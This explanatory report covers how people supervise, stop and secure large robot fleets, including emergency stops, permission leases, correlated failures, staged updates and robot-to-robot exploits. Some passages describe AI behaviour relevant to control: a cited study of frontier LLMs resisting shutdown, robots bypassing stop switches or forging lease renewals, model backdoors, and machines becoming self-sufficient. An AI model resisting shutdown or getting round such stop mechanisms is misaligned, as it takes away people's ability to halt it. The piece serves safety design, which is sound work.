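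Learning from interventions could also make surges in requests for help harder to handle. As the robots learn to deal with common problems, requests fall and the operator has a strong incentive to cut staff. The problems that remain are unusual, and some can affect the whole fleet at once. An operator that has gone from 50 remote workers to five because its robots improved has fewer people to respond to a blackout.

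### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest numbers of robots directed by one person come from the military. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called OFFSET, in which teams took large groups of ground and air robots to Army sites built for urban training. By the standard formula, if each vehicle needed 30 seconds of attention at a time, it would have to work unattended for about 50 minutes in between to allow a fan-out of 100.

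Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of a commander supervising 100 vehicles of different types in the programme's final exercise. According to Oregon State University, commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise sensors also recorded their bodies' responses. Adams and colleagues combined five components of workload into one estimate, with a threshold for overload.

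The estimate often crossed that threshold, but the commander completed the missions. Adams said the overloads lasted just a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in one particularly challenging multi-day exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that set out to have one operator direct more than 150 vehicles.

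This is strong evidence that one trained person can run a large group of real robots outdoors, much stronger than a simulation with four drones. The 3 per cent is harder to interpret, because an overload probably comes when several things go wrong together, and those few minutes may be when the commander's judgement matters most. A completed mission also doesn't prove that the commander noticed everything that went wrong.

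A sudden increase in the number of robots may be a problem in itself. In one of two experiments by Hunt and colleagues, 18 people watched seven-second clips of between 8 and 24 simulated drones and had to name the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. When a clip had eight more drones than the one before, people did worse than when the number had stayed the same. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. The task is artificial, because software could easily report a missing drone, but a remote worker faces a much bigger jump when many cars stall at once after a quiet afternoon.

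### Giving goals instead of orders

OFFSET's commanders coped with 100 vehicles because they did not drive them. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who chooses a play for the whole team and makes small adjustments. Waymo's new ability to mark a blackout area works on the same principle. One person's decision to mark a district applies to every car there and could replace hundreds of separate answers, but a mistake in the marking would also affect all those cars.

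A commander can leave even more to the robots. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), which includes tests at an OFFSET exercise, a person marks areas of interest on a tablet. Each robot compares where the group has been spending its time with where the person wants it to, and moves to reduce the difference. If the person gives a car park half the total weight, the group will eventually spend about half its time there. Nobody picks which robots go there, and if one breaks down, the others make up for it. The researchers expected this to reduce the strain on the operator but had not yet tested that.

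Marking the car park takes no longer for 200 robots than for 20, so the time needed for each intervention no longer limits fan-out. But the person doesn't know which robot will cross which road, or when. Suppose a duty manager tells 40 hospital robots to get all the dirty linen to the basement by six o'clock. They meet the deadline by filling both lifts at a quarter to six, leaving a patient on a trolley waiting upstairs. A manager sending each robot individually would have noticed the problem by the fifth robot sent to the same lift.

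The software could show the manager a forecast before carrying out the order, but forecasts of this kind are still poor. Amazon's best DeepFleet model was off by almost nine metres after a minute. A hospital with patients and visitors in the corridors would be harder to predict than a warehouse.

Plays are a reasonable compromise because a commander who has rehearsed one knows roughly what the group should do next and can notice when it does something else. But somebody has to write the play beforehand, and until December 2025 Waymo had no adequate play for a blackout that lasted into the evening.

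People who direct a group by goals still have to deal with single robots. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often need access to individual robots to diagnose faults, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that in unexpected conditions a person may not understand a highly automated system well enough to judge whether to step in. When something goes wrong, a manager who has been directing 200 robots as one group may have to work out what a particular robot was doing without having followed it. If many robots go wrong together, the manager has to do this for each in turn, and the number one person can handle falls back towards the 21 or 7 given by the standard estimate.

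## Why is a network of robots harder to stop than one robot?

A manager who can't work out what 200 robots are doing may prefer to stop them all and investigate afterwards. Pressing a button usually stops one robot, and engineers have had decades to get that button right, but it doesn't work as well for a fleet.

### How one robot stops

A factory robot normally has a red emergency stop button within reach of the people around it, who can press it without logging in or finding a manager. *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, called for such buttons wherever people might need them, and for emergency stops to override all other controls. *stop and emergency stop function*, a guide from the motor maker Kollmorgen, adds that one person must be able to trigger the stop by hand.

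Pressing a robot's emergency stop button doesn't always cut the power at once. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, lists three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In category 1, the motors bring the robot to a controlled halt and then lose power. In category 2, the robot halts but the power stays on so it can hold its position. Universal Robots uses category 1 for its emergency button and category 2 when a device such as a light curtain detects that someone has come too close.

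Engineers keep these functions separate from the software that chooses the robot's movements. A learned policy contains millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can test it in every situation. A stop that ran through the policy could fail when the policy goes wrong, which is when people need the stop most. A simple circuit that cuts motor power has few enough parts for engineers to check them all. OSHA's current technical manual says that the safety-related parts of a robot's controls must meet stricter design and testing rules than the rest. It also describes limiting devices, which keep a robot within its permitted space and work independently of its program.

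Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that carries goods in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes adding a small safety computer to the robot itself. The computer can intervene when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Even so, Agility has kept every Digit it has deployed behind physical barriers.

### When standing still is dangerous

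A safe state is the condition a robot should enter when someone tells it to stop or when it loses contact. For a wheeled cart, standing still is usually good enough. A drone that stops its motors falls, so its safe state may be to hover briefly and then land.

Cutting the power can be dangerous even when the robot is an arm bolted to the floor. OSHA warned in 1987 that the arm could drop or fling whatever it was holding, so it recommended brakes. In one accident OSHA describes, an emergency stop delayed the release of compressed air stored in the machine, and the arm later moved suddenly and jammed the operator's thumb.

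Walking robots need power to stay upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that the company's four-legged robot, Spot, will drop if its motors lose power abruptly. Supervisors can choose a gentler stop, in which Spot halts, sits down and then cuts the power. An earlier version of Agility's robot Digit relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and fell over if communication between them failed. Later versions come to a controlled stop instead. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* reports that the next model can avoid a nearby person, stop or sit down. It weighs 129 kg, so a fall could badly hurt someone.

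The right safe state also depends on what the robot is doing. In the invented hospital, an empty robot can stop where it is, unless it is in front of a fire door. One carrying hot soup should put it down first. One helping to lift a patient has to keep holding on, with its power on, until a nurse arrives. Somebody has to plan for cases like these before the robots start work, because there won't be time during an emergency.

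Gentler stops also depend on more software. A humanoid can sit down safely only if its balance software works, whereas cutting the power works even if almost everything else has failed. If a supervisor doesn't trust the balance software, the best remaining choice may be to cut the power and let the robot fall.

### An order that must reach every robot

A person who presses the stop button on one robot can see whether it stops. A fleet has to receive the order by radio, and some of its robots may be in lifts or behind steel shelves. Suppose each robot receives a stop order 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The order then reaches every robot 99 per cent of the time in a fleet of ten, but only 37 per cent of the time in a fleet of 1,000, where an average of one robot per order keeps running.

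Repeating the stop order helps if a robot missed it because of brief interference, but not if the robot is in a basement with no signal. The robots can also confirm that they have stopped, so the manager knows which ones haven't replied. But a robot that hasn't replied may have missed the order, or it may have stopped and switched off its radio.

Robots in a mesh network can pass an order to stop on to each other. Whether it reaches every robot depends largely on how many neighbours each one has within radio range. Mathematicians have studied this for points scattered at random over a flat area, each linked to every other point within a fixed distance. When the average number of neighbours is low, the points form many small, separate groups. Above a critical average, one group stretches across the whole area. Nobody knows the exact critical value, but *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*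 (2012) cites simulations that put it between 4.508 and 4.515, with 99.99 per cent confidence.

A connected group of robots can stretch across the whole area and still leave some robots out. According to *Mobile Geometric Graphs, and Detection and Communication Problems in Mobile Wireless Networks* (2010), connecting every point in a large network of *n* points takes about ln *n* neighbours per point on average. This is roughly 7 neighbours for 1,000 robots and 14 for a million, so a larger fleet needs denser links to deliver the same order to every robot.

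### Networks that survive losses

If the order doesn't get through, people can start switching off robots by hand. The others may go on coordinating for a long time. Suppose each robot has an average of 12 neighbours, and people switch off robots at random. Those still running remain randomly scattered, only more thinly. The large group breaks up when their average number of neighbours falls to the critical value. Kong and Yeh (2009), in *Wireless Network Resilience to Degree-Dependent and Cascading Node Failures*, give the share of robots that people would have to remove:

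share removed = 1 − critical average ÷ actual average = 1 − 4.51 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.62

To stop the network, someone would have to remove about 62 per cent of its robots. In a fleet of 1,000, that is about 620 robots, and one person who took two minutes to remove each would need almost 21 hours.

Well before then, a few robots would be out of everyone's range. When half the fleet is off, the 500 robots still running have an average of 6 neighbours each. In this model, about one in 400 of them, or roughly one robot, has no neighbour at all. So most of the robots can keep coordinating even when the network can't carry a stop order to all of them.

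The formula assumes a large flat area, random positions, a fixed radio range and robots that drop out independently of each other. A hospital breaks most of these assumptions. Its walls block signals, its robots gather near the lifts, and a single robot on the stairs may be the only link to the basement. Switching off that robot would isolate the basement, so someone who knows the building could break up the network much sooner than the formula predicts. The network may also break up sooner by itself, because as robots drop out, the remaining ones have to carry more messages, which can overload them or drain their batteries.

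Kong and Yeh also considered losses that depend on how many neighbours a machine has. They proved that a network can survive losing every machine above a certain number of neighbours, as long as the others fail rarely enough. But in a network with an average of 12 neighbours, the cut-off used in their proof is more than 240, and practically no robot would have that many. The result therefore gives little idea of how the network would cope with a well-planned attempt to break it up, such as by removing the best-connected robots.

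Engineers normally design networks to have this resilience. Kong and Yeh write that a central concern for designers is keeping a network in communication despite attacks, natural hazards and drained batteries. Rescue robots would be of little use if they lost touch whenever a few batteries ran down. Good connections also help operators stop the robots, since a dense network is more likely to carry the order to every robot.

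Breaking up the network doesn't stop the robots. Each fragment can keep working and becomes harder to reach. Robots that coordinate by watching each other, as Figure's two humanoids did, may not be affected.

### Robots in many places

People can walk around a warehouse and switch off its robots. If the robots are spread over many sites and homes, people may have to travel to them, as Alt and colleagues expect, which limits how fast anyone can intervene.

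Suppose a company has sold 10,000 household robots and discovers a fault that it can't correct or stop remotely. Fifty technicians, each visiting eight homes a day, would need five working weeks to reach every robot, even if every owner were at home and let them in. Until a technician arrived, each robot would keep running.

Owners could do most of this work themselves if each robot had a switch that was easy to find. If 90 per cent of them turned their robots off after a phone call, the fifty technicians could visit the other 1,000 homes in two and a half days. A simple switch is therefore very useful in a large fleet, even though each press stops only one robot. The company also has to know where its robots are, which gets harder as owners move house or sell their robots.

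### Work that depends on the robots

If ten robots make a tenth of a hospital's deliveries, the porters could cover for them overnight, but nobody could cover for 200 robots that make all the deliveries. Stopped robots may also get in the way, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

Managers are likely to hesitate most early on, when the signs of trouble are weak but the cost of stopping is certain. They might wait until a small fault has become serious.

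Partial stops can make the decision easier. A manager could stop the robots on one ward, or slow them all down while someone investigates. FORT Robotics (2023), which makes safety equipment for machines, said its Endpoint Controller could order many machines at once to stop, pause, crawl or respond to a fire alarm. A crawling robot can still bring blood to the operating theatre, but it is still running the software that caused the concern. Hospitals could also practise by stopping the robots in one wing for an hour each month, and would soon find out which jobs only the robots can do.

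### Permission leases

A permission lease gives a robot authority to operate for a limited time. If a supervisor doesn't renew the lease, it expires and the robot enters its safe state. Leases are the main engineering response to stop orders that don't arrive, because a supervisor can stop the robots by ceasing to send renewals, without having to reach each one. A robot in a basement with no signal will stop because it can't receive a renewal, and robots in 10,000 homes can be stopped without anyone visiting them.

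Factories have long used a hand-held version. OSHA's manual describes a three-position enabling device that a worker holds while standing near a robot. The robot can move only while the worker keeps the device in the middle position. Either letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, which is useful because a frightened person may do either.

Boston Dynamics' Spot robot can be set to shut down when its remote supervisor stops checking in. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which the robot records the event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts to return after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a similar service that also guards against old messages. The robot sends a new number each time, and the supervisor's program has to send it back with every binary digit flipped. A correct reply is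 good evidence that the program is running, but not that a person is paying attention. A program that checked in automatically would keep the robot running after its supervisor had gone home. Spot's operator can also choose to use neither service.

The cost of a lease is that robots stop when nothing is wrong, simply because they have lost the signal for too long. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 robots, each of which loses its signal once a day for 10 seconds on average. Suppose also that the lengths of these losses follow an exponential distribution, in which short losses are common and long ones increasingly rare. Then:

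needless stops per day = robots × losses per robot per day × e^(−lease ÷ average loss)

Here e is about 2.718. A longer lease prevents most of these stops, but a robot that has gone wrong can also travel further before the lease expires. The table assumes that such a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

| Lease | Needless stops per day | Distance a robot can travel before the lease lapses |
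|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 368 | 15 m |
| 30 seconds | 50 | 45 m |
| 60 seconds | 2.5 | 90 m |
| 120 seconds | 0.006, or about two a year | 180 m |

Responding in stages reduces the disruption. With the timings in Boston Dynamics' example, each day about 223 of these robots would turn back after 15 seconds without a signal. At most 82 would then cut their motor power, and probably fewer, since turning back might restore the signal.

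These figures assume that each robot renews its lease almost continuously, so the full lease remains when the signal is lost. If robots renewed only every 10 seconds, a 30-second lease would cause about 86 needless stops a day instead of 50. Real signal losses may also last longer than the exponential distribution predicts, and a robot that loses its signal behind a steel door for ten minutes will exceed every lease in the table.

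In the worst case, the server that sends renewals crashes and all 1,000 robots stop within a minute or so, wherever they are. Each backup server would make this less likely, but it would also be another server that supervisors have to shut down when they want to stop the fleet.

Robots could relay renewals through a mesh network, which would help those in places with poor reception. But if they could also create renewals, a group of robots could keep itself running indefinitely. Engineers could prevent this by giving each renewal an expiry time and a digital signature that only the supervisor's computer can produce. The robots could then pass renewals on but not forge or extend them. The safeguard fails if the secret signing key leaks to the robots or if a robot's clock is wrong.

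Leases don't solve the problem of dependence. A supervisor who is afraid to press the stop button will be just as afraid to let the lease lapse. A company tired of fifty needless stops a day can also lengthen the lease or disable the lease requirement.

### Other ways to stop a fleet

A single broadcast signal can halt every robot within range almost immediately, while a lease may take a minute to lapse. The two work well together because the broadcast stops most of the fleet and the lapsed lease stops any robot that missed the signal.

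Stop buttons on walls and machines work best when the danger stays in one place. FORT Robotics (2026) says fixed buttons are becoming less effective as companies adopt mobile machines. The company has an interest in saying so, since it launched a wearable wireless stop button in January, but a wall button is little help when the robot is at the other end of the building. A button on the robot moves with it, though someone has to get close enough to press it, which may be dangerous if the robot is swinging a heavy load.

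A robot stops when its battery runs out, even if no one orders it to. Digit 5 can run for 90 minutes on a charge, but it recharges in nine minutes and can work for more than 20 hours a day, so its battery does little to limit it as long as it can reach a working charger. If the building's manager cuts the power to the chargers, every robot should run down within about an hour and a half. That is far too slow to save someone from a collision, but it could end a long malfunction in a fleet that no longer responds to orders. The robots should sit down before their batteries run out, and none of them should be able to plug itself in elsewhere.

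Agility is working with FORT Robotics on safety equipment for a whole site. Agility Robotics' *Agility and FORT Robotics Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Humanoid Robot Safety*, from October 2026, describes three parts: a hand-held controller with an emergency stop for on-site staff, a component that handles communication on the robot, and an "Offboard Safety Bridge" that connects Digit to external safety systems. With this connection, a site's fire alarm could, for example, send every robot to a safe state.

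Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, presents the partnership between Agility and FORT as part of the move from testing single robots to deploying whole fleets, and expects Digit 5 to ship in 2027. The partnership is currently based on a memorandum of understanding, and the companies have not said how many robots the bridge could stop at once or how quickly. A useful trial would stop a few hundred robots while they were working and count how many reached a safe state.

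### If the learned software is at fault

All these methods can work when a robot's policy is faulty, if the policy can't block them. A button that acts directly on motor power should work whatever the policy does. Broadcasts and leases are just as dependable if a separate safety computer receives them and can cut the power. If they are only messages to the policy, a faulty policy may fail to act on them. Cutting power to the chargers also works, as long as the robots have no other source of electricity.

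Safety systems for whole sites are harder to judge because some of them also use learned software. FORT Robotics' *FORT Extends Trust Layer by adding Outside-In Safety with NVIDIA Halos* (2026) describes a system that watches robots through sensors around the building and uses AI to interpret the sensor data. This could help when a robot's own view is blocked. But if the AI fails to recognise a person lying behind a pallet, it won't trigger a stop, even if the stop circuit works. A worker who sees the danger can still press a stop button. Agility, which plans to use NVIDIA's hardware to detect people near Digit 5, says that companies must measure how often such AI fails and check whether its performance declines over time.

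A stop device on a robot is also harder to protect if the robot has capable hands. Alt and colleagues warn that a robot with physical access to its own hardware could remove its safeguards. A repair robot that has learned to restart stalled machines might bypass a stop switch because it treats the switch as the fault, even if it has no wish to keep running. It therefore makes sense to keep some controls where robots can't reach them, such as the power supply to the chargers and the computer that signs the leases.

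Language models can now control robots directly, but Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several leading models sometimes acted to avoid being switched off. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a rival explanation, that the instructions didn't make clear whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. On either explanation, engineers shouldn't rely on a language model to carry out an emergency stop, because it might not stop the robot.

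## How do faults and intrusions spread from robot to robot?

An operator is most likely to need to stop a whole fleet when many of its robots go wrong together. In the invented hospital, this could happen in four ways. The shared policy might never have learned to recognise glass doors, so every robot drives into the new one on the third floor. The company might send an overnight update that makes all the robots drop trays. A robot with a broken sensor might report that a working lift is out of order, and the other robots, though not faulty themselves, would crowd into the remaining lift. Or an intruder might put malicious software on one robot, which then passes it on to the next.

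These problems need different remedies. Withdrawing last night's update won't fix a policy that could never recognise glass, and even robots with a perfect policy will go to the wrong lift if they act on a false report.

### One at a time or all at once

In a correlated failure, many robots fail at once from a single cause. Take a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The fleet averages one failure every ten days. If the failures are independent, five or more robots would fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years, so a few spare robots and one mechanic would be plenty.

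Now suppose the robots fail only when a single event affects all of them, such as an error in a shared clock, and that this event also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day. The average is still 0.1 failures a day, but the operator sees no failures for 27 years, on average, and then 1,000 in one day.

A good service record is weak evidence that a fleet is free of this kind of danger. Over three years, independent failures would disable about 110 robots, giving engineers many chances to find the cause. The fleet with the shared trigger has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the same three years without a single failure, so it would probably look more reliable. Adding robots helps reveal the danger only if one of them can encounter the trigger before the rest do. A large fleet will encounter an unusual doorway sooner than a small one, but it won't experience a citywide blackout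 any sooner.

### Flaws older than the robot

Every copy of a policy has the same weaknesses, such as the cautious rule about dark traffic signals that helped overwhelm Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

Robots can also inherit flaws from the AI models they are built on. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, points out that many systems now rely on the same general-purpose image models, such as CLIP. A weakness in one of these models passes to every system built on it. Perlo and colleagues describe the same problem with language models, which can be tricked into ignoring safety rules and pass this weakness on to the robots they control. Two rival companies' fleets could therefore fail together, even if neither company has seen the other's software.

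Attackers can create a shared flaw on purpose. Li and colleagues describe backdoors, hidden triggers that somebody plants in a model. The model works normally until the trigger appears. The figure of 27 years does not apply to a backdoor, because the attacker chooses when to trigger it.

Li and colleagues sort attacks by the part of a robot's software that they affect, such as perception, memory or tool use. They use "cascading failure" to mean an error that spreads between layers of this software, not between robots. Some of the attacks could still do more damage in a fleet. For example, Li and colleagues warn that corrupted memories can make a robot repeat unsafe behaviour. If robots pool their recordings to train a shared policy, a corrupted recording from one robot could affect how they all behave.

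### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stalled in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that calls to the police began at 8:57 pm. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

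Police said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could get out safely. The Republic reports that some were afraid to, because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time. Customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

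The police blamed a "system failure" but didn't explain what had failed. If they were right, this is a clearer case of correlated failure than the San Francisco blackout, where the power cut came from outside the fleet. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

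Two unconfirmed accounts of the stoppage contradict each other. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes it to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers but gives no source. Carscoops (2026) cites one unnamed person, who said Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. The two explanations would call for different remedies. If the connection failed, each car may have entered its safe state as designed, and the mistake was to treat a traffic lane as a safe place to stop. A permission lease would cause the same jam if its expiry put cars into the same safe state. If engineers gave the order, they should have tried it on a few cars first.

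Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day and reopened it to passengers in three districts about four months later. The authorities also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences to Baidu's competitors until after an industry-wide safety review.

### Bad updates

A bad update spreads through a fleet as easily as a good one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it in under an hour and a half, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and people had to repair them by hand.

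A learning fleet is exposed to this more often because each round of training produces another update, and some rounds make the policy worse. This happened with the robots that copied their own successes at random.

The usual precaution is a staged update. A company installs the new version on ten robots, then on a hundred, and only then on the rest, and it stops if the early robots do badly. If each updated robot has a chance *p* of failing on any day, independently of the others, then:

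chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^(robots × days)

The table shows what this means for a fairly common fault and a rare one.

| Trial | Fault with a daily chance of 1 in 100 | Fault with a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for 1 day | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 robots for 1 day | 63% | 1% |
| 100 robots for 3 days | 95% | 3% |
| 100 robots for 30 days | almost 100% | 26% |

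Staging is therefore a good way to catch a common fault before it reaches the whole fleet, but it will usually miss a rare one. It also misses problems that appear only under conditions absent from the trial, such as heavy snow or the trigger of a backdoor. Testing ten robots on one quiet ward would reveal nothing about the basement, so the company should choose robots from every part of the hospital. It should also compare them with robots that do similar work on the old version, since a few robots will fail in any week for reasons unrelated to the update.

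A fleet that retrains its policy every day will produce two more versions before a three-day trial ends, so the company has to slow the learning or skip some of the testing. The choice is harder for security fixes, because each day of a staged release leaves the remaining robots open to an intruder who already knows about the flaw. Engineers may reasonably send an urgent fix to every robot at once, though a fix written in a hurry is more likely to contain a mistake.

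If a bad version gets through anyway, the company can roll the robots back to the previous version. This works best if each robot keeps the old version on board and a separate program can restore it, because the new version may be too broken to download anything. But restoring an old version also restores its security holes. And in a fleet that learns from its own recordings, the bad version's recordings may still be in the training data. Suppose the updated robots had learned to save time by forcing drawers shut, and an automatic detector had marked those attempts as successes. Unless somebody deletes the recordings, the next version could learn the same habit from them.

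Staged updates and rollbacks both leave a fleet running two versions for a while. If the robots learned their own signalling code, those on different versions might not be able to interpret each other's signals, so even a careful update could cause confusion.

### False reports

A robot that acts on messages from other robots can make mistakes even if it has no fault itself. A false message may come from a broken sensor or an intruder, and the robots that receive it may not be able to tell which.

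One defence is to discard extreme reports before averaging the rest. Suppose five hospital robots are estimating how many minutes they will have to wait for a lift. One estimates 10 and receives 9, 11, 12 and a false 500 from the others. The average of all five is 108.4, which would make the robot look for another route. If it drops the highest and lowest numbers first, it averages 10, 11 and 12 and gets 11.

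A less extreme false number would survive the filter but do much less damage. If only one of the five numbers is false and it isn't the highest or the lowest, it must fall between two honest ones. A hijacked robot can therefore shift the result a little, but not outside the range of the honest estimates.

A robot has to discard more reports to withstand more neighbours that send false numbers. If up to *f* of its neighbours may be sending them, it drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest numbers it receives. The usual guarantee that the reliable robots will agree requires each robot to have at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours, so that at least *f* + 1 of them are reliable. Each robot therefore needs at least three neighbours if one may be unreliable, and at least seven if three may be.

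The links also have to be in the right places. Suppose two wards have ten robots each, and every robot is linked to the other nine on its ward and to one on the other ward. If the robots on one ward all hold an estimate of 10 and those on the other all hold 20, each robot discards the single report from the other ward as extreme. The wards never agree, even though no robot is sending false reports. The guarantee holds if, for any two groups with no robots in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours outside its own group. A basement robot that can reach only the robot on the stairs breaks this condition, and it cannot check what that robot tells it.

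Filtering is also unsuitable for information that only one robot has. If a single robot finds smoke in a store room, its report will be the extreme one, and the others will discard it. A sensible design would send a second robot to look, or alert a person, instead of taking an average. Filtering also needs an accurate count of neighbours, because an intruder who can make one robot appear to be twenty will outnumber the real ones. The operator therefore has to give each robot an identity that others can't forge.

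The filter can fail completely if the robots' errors are correlated. If four of the five robots run the same policy and misread the same display, the filter may discard the one correct number.

### Malicious software that passes between robots

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of two four-legged and two humanoid robot models made by Unitree, a Chinese company. An intruder within radio range could use the flaw to take complete control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers said that a compromised robot could then find and take over others nearby without further human involvement.

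They had first contacted Unitree in May and said it stopped replying in July, so they went public. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid in August 2026 and tested whether an attack could pass from one robot to another. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that the test involved only two robots in the same room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread in a busy building. Laflamme also warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 40 kilograms.

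Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the cloud service part of the problem within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robot's own software were harder to fix, and SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly confirmed a corrected version by 27 August.

Researchers examine Unitree's robots partly because they are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of published flaws doesn't prove that its competitors are safer. Still, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds large differences between makers, and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a common benchmark for good security. It also points out that Unitree's humanoid and four-legged robots share much of their software and the same cloud service, so a flaw in one model may exist in the others. Modern Robotics' *Hacked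 robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports a flaw that let strangers control other people's robot vacuums, though it describes the practical risk to most homes as small.

How far malicious software spreads depends on how many other robots each compromised robot infects before somebody disconnects it. If the average is two, one compromised robot becomes 1,023 after nine rounds. If the average is one half, the outbreak ends after a total of about two robots. Household robots in separate homes rarely come within radio range of each other, but hospital delivery robots pass each other all day. The links in a mesh network help carry a stop order to every robot, but they may also help an intruder reach them unless each robot checks who sent a message and refuses to install software that its maker hasn't signed.

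### Running more than one policy

An operator can limit the damage from a shared flaw by running different policies on different robots. Suppose the earlier fleet of 1,000 robots is split evenly among several policies, each with its own trigger, and each trigger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any day, independently of the others.

| Number of policies | Robots that fail together | Average time between failures |
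|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 27 years |
| 4 | 250 | 6.8 years |
| 20 | 50 | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 days |

The average number of failures per year is the same in every row. Using more policies only splits the failures into smaller groups that happen more often. This clearly helps a hospital that can manage without 250 robots but not without 1,000. But if losing 250 is enough to close the operating theatres, they would close four times as often with four policies as with one.

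Variety also reduces the benefit of learning together. Judging by the phone-packing results in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a company that split 96 robots into six groups that learned separately might have about eight times as many ordinary failures. Few managers would accept those extra failures every day to make a rare disaster smaller.

The groups could instead share their recordings but train different kinds of policy on them. This should keep much of the benefit, but also some of the shared flaws. If none of the recordings shows snow, none of the policies will have learned to drive in it. If the policies all use the same image model, they will share its weaknesses. Using different policies also would not have fixed the Unitree flaw, which was in the software for setting up a robot's wireless connection.

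A cheaper option is to keep a small reserve. The hospital could run 180 of its 200 robots on the newest shared policy and the other 20 on a simpler system from a different supplier. It would give those 20 enough regular work to show that they can carry blood to the operating theatre. They would be slower and clumsier than the rest, and would seem a waste of money on most days.

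## Could a robot network repair and enlarge itself?

Robots that no longer respond to orders still wear out. In the invented hospital, batteries lose capacity and motors burn out, and technicians from the leasing company replace them. If the company stopped sending technicians and spare parts, the fleet would shrink. Withholding maintenance works without a radio link or a policy that follows orders, but it is slow.

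How slowly the network would fail without human help depends on how much the robots can repair themselves. Suppose each of the hospital's 200 robots breaks down at random, once every 100 days on average. Without technicians, half of them would be out of action after about 69 days. If the robots could fix 90% of breakdowns themselves, using parts from the store room, reaching that point would take almost two years. They would still depend on people, but withholding help would be nearly useless in an emergency.

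Self-sufficiency is the ability of machines to power, repair and replace themselves without human work. Coefficient Giving wants researchers to find out when robots could operate at scale without human maintenance, and whether there are ways to make AI systems more reliant on people. A hospital could make its robots slightly more reliant on staff by keeping spare motors in a room that the robots can't open. But such measures make repairs slower and more expensive, so operators have a commercial reason to drop them.

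### What the machines would have to do

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR proposes a strict test. The machines would pass if they could keep themselves running and keep increasing in number after a plague killed every human. They would have to run mines, power plants and chip factories as well as repair robots.

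No single robot would need all these skills. Davidson and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that individual robots probably won't copy themselves, but a set of factories might copy itself, with machines making parts for other machines.

| Need | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Recharge at charging stations | Build and repair the stations, power lines and power plants |
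| Maintenance | Restart failed programs | Repair hardware and replace worn parts |
| Parts | Produce standard components in large numbers | Set up supply chains, and adjust and repair the machines |
| Chips | Most of the routine steps, Lee expects | Fix the equipment, often using knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Mining | Dig and haul, mostly under human control | Operate, supervise and repair machines on site |
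| Assembly | Repeat set tasks in factories | Bring parts, do awkward jobs and build new factories |

Parts are a particular problem for humanoid robots. Elon Musk has said that almost all the components of Tesla's Optimus are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

A network could automate most of the tasks in this table and still depend on many people. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where machines do 99 per cent of the work. Someone still has to be there to do the last 1 per cent, and people are also needed at telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

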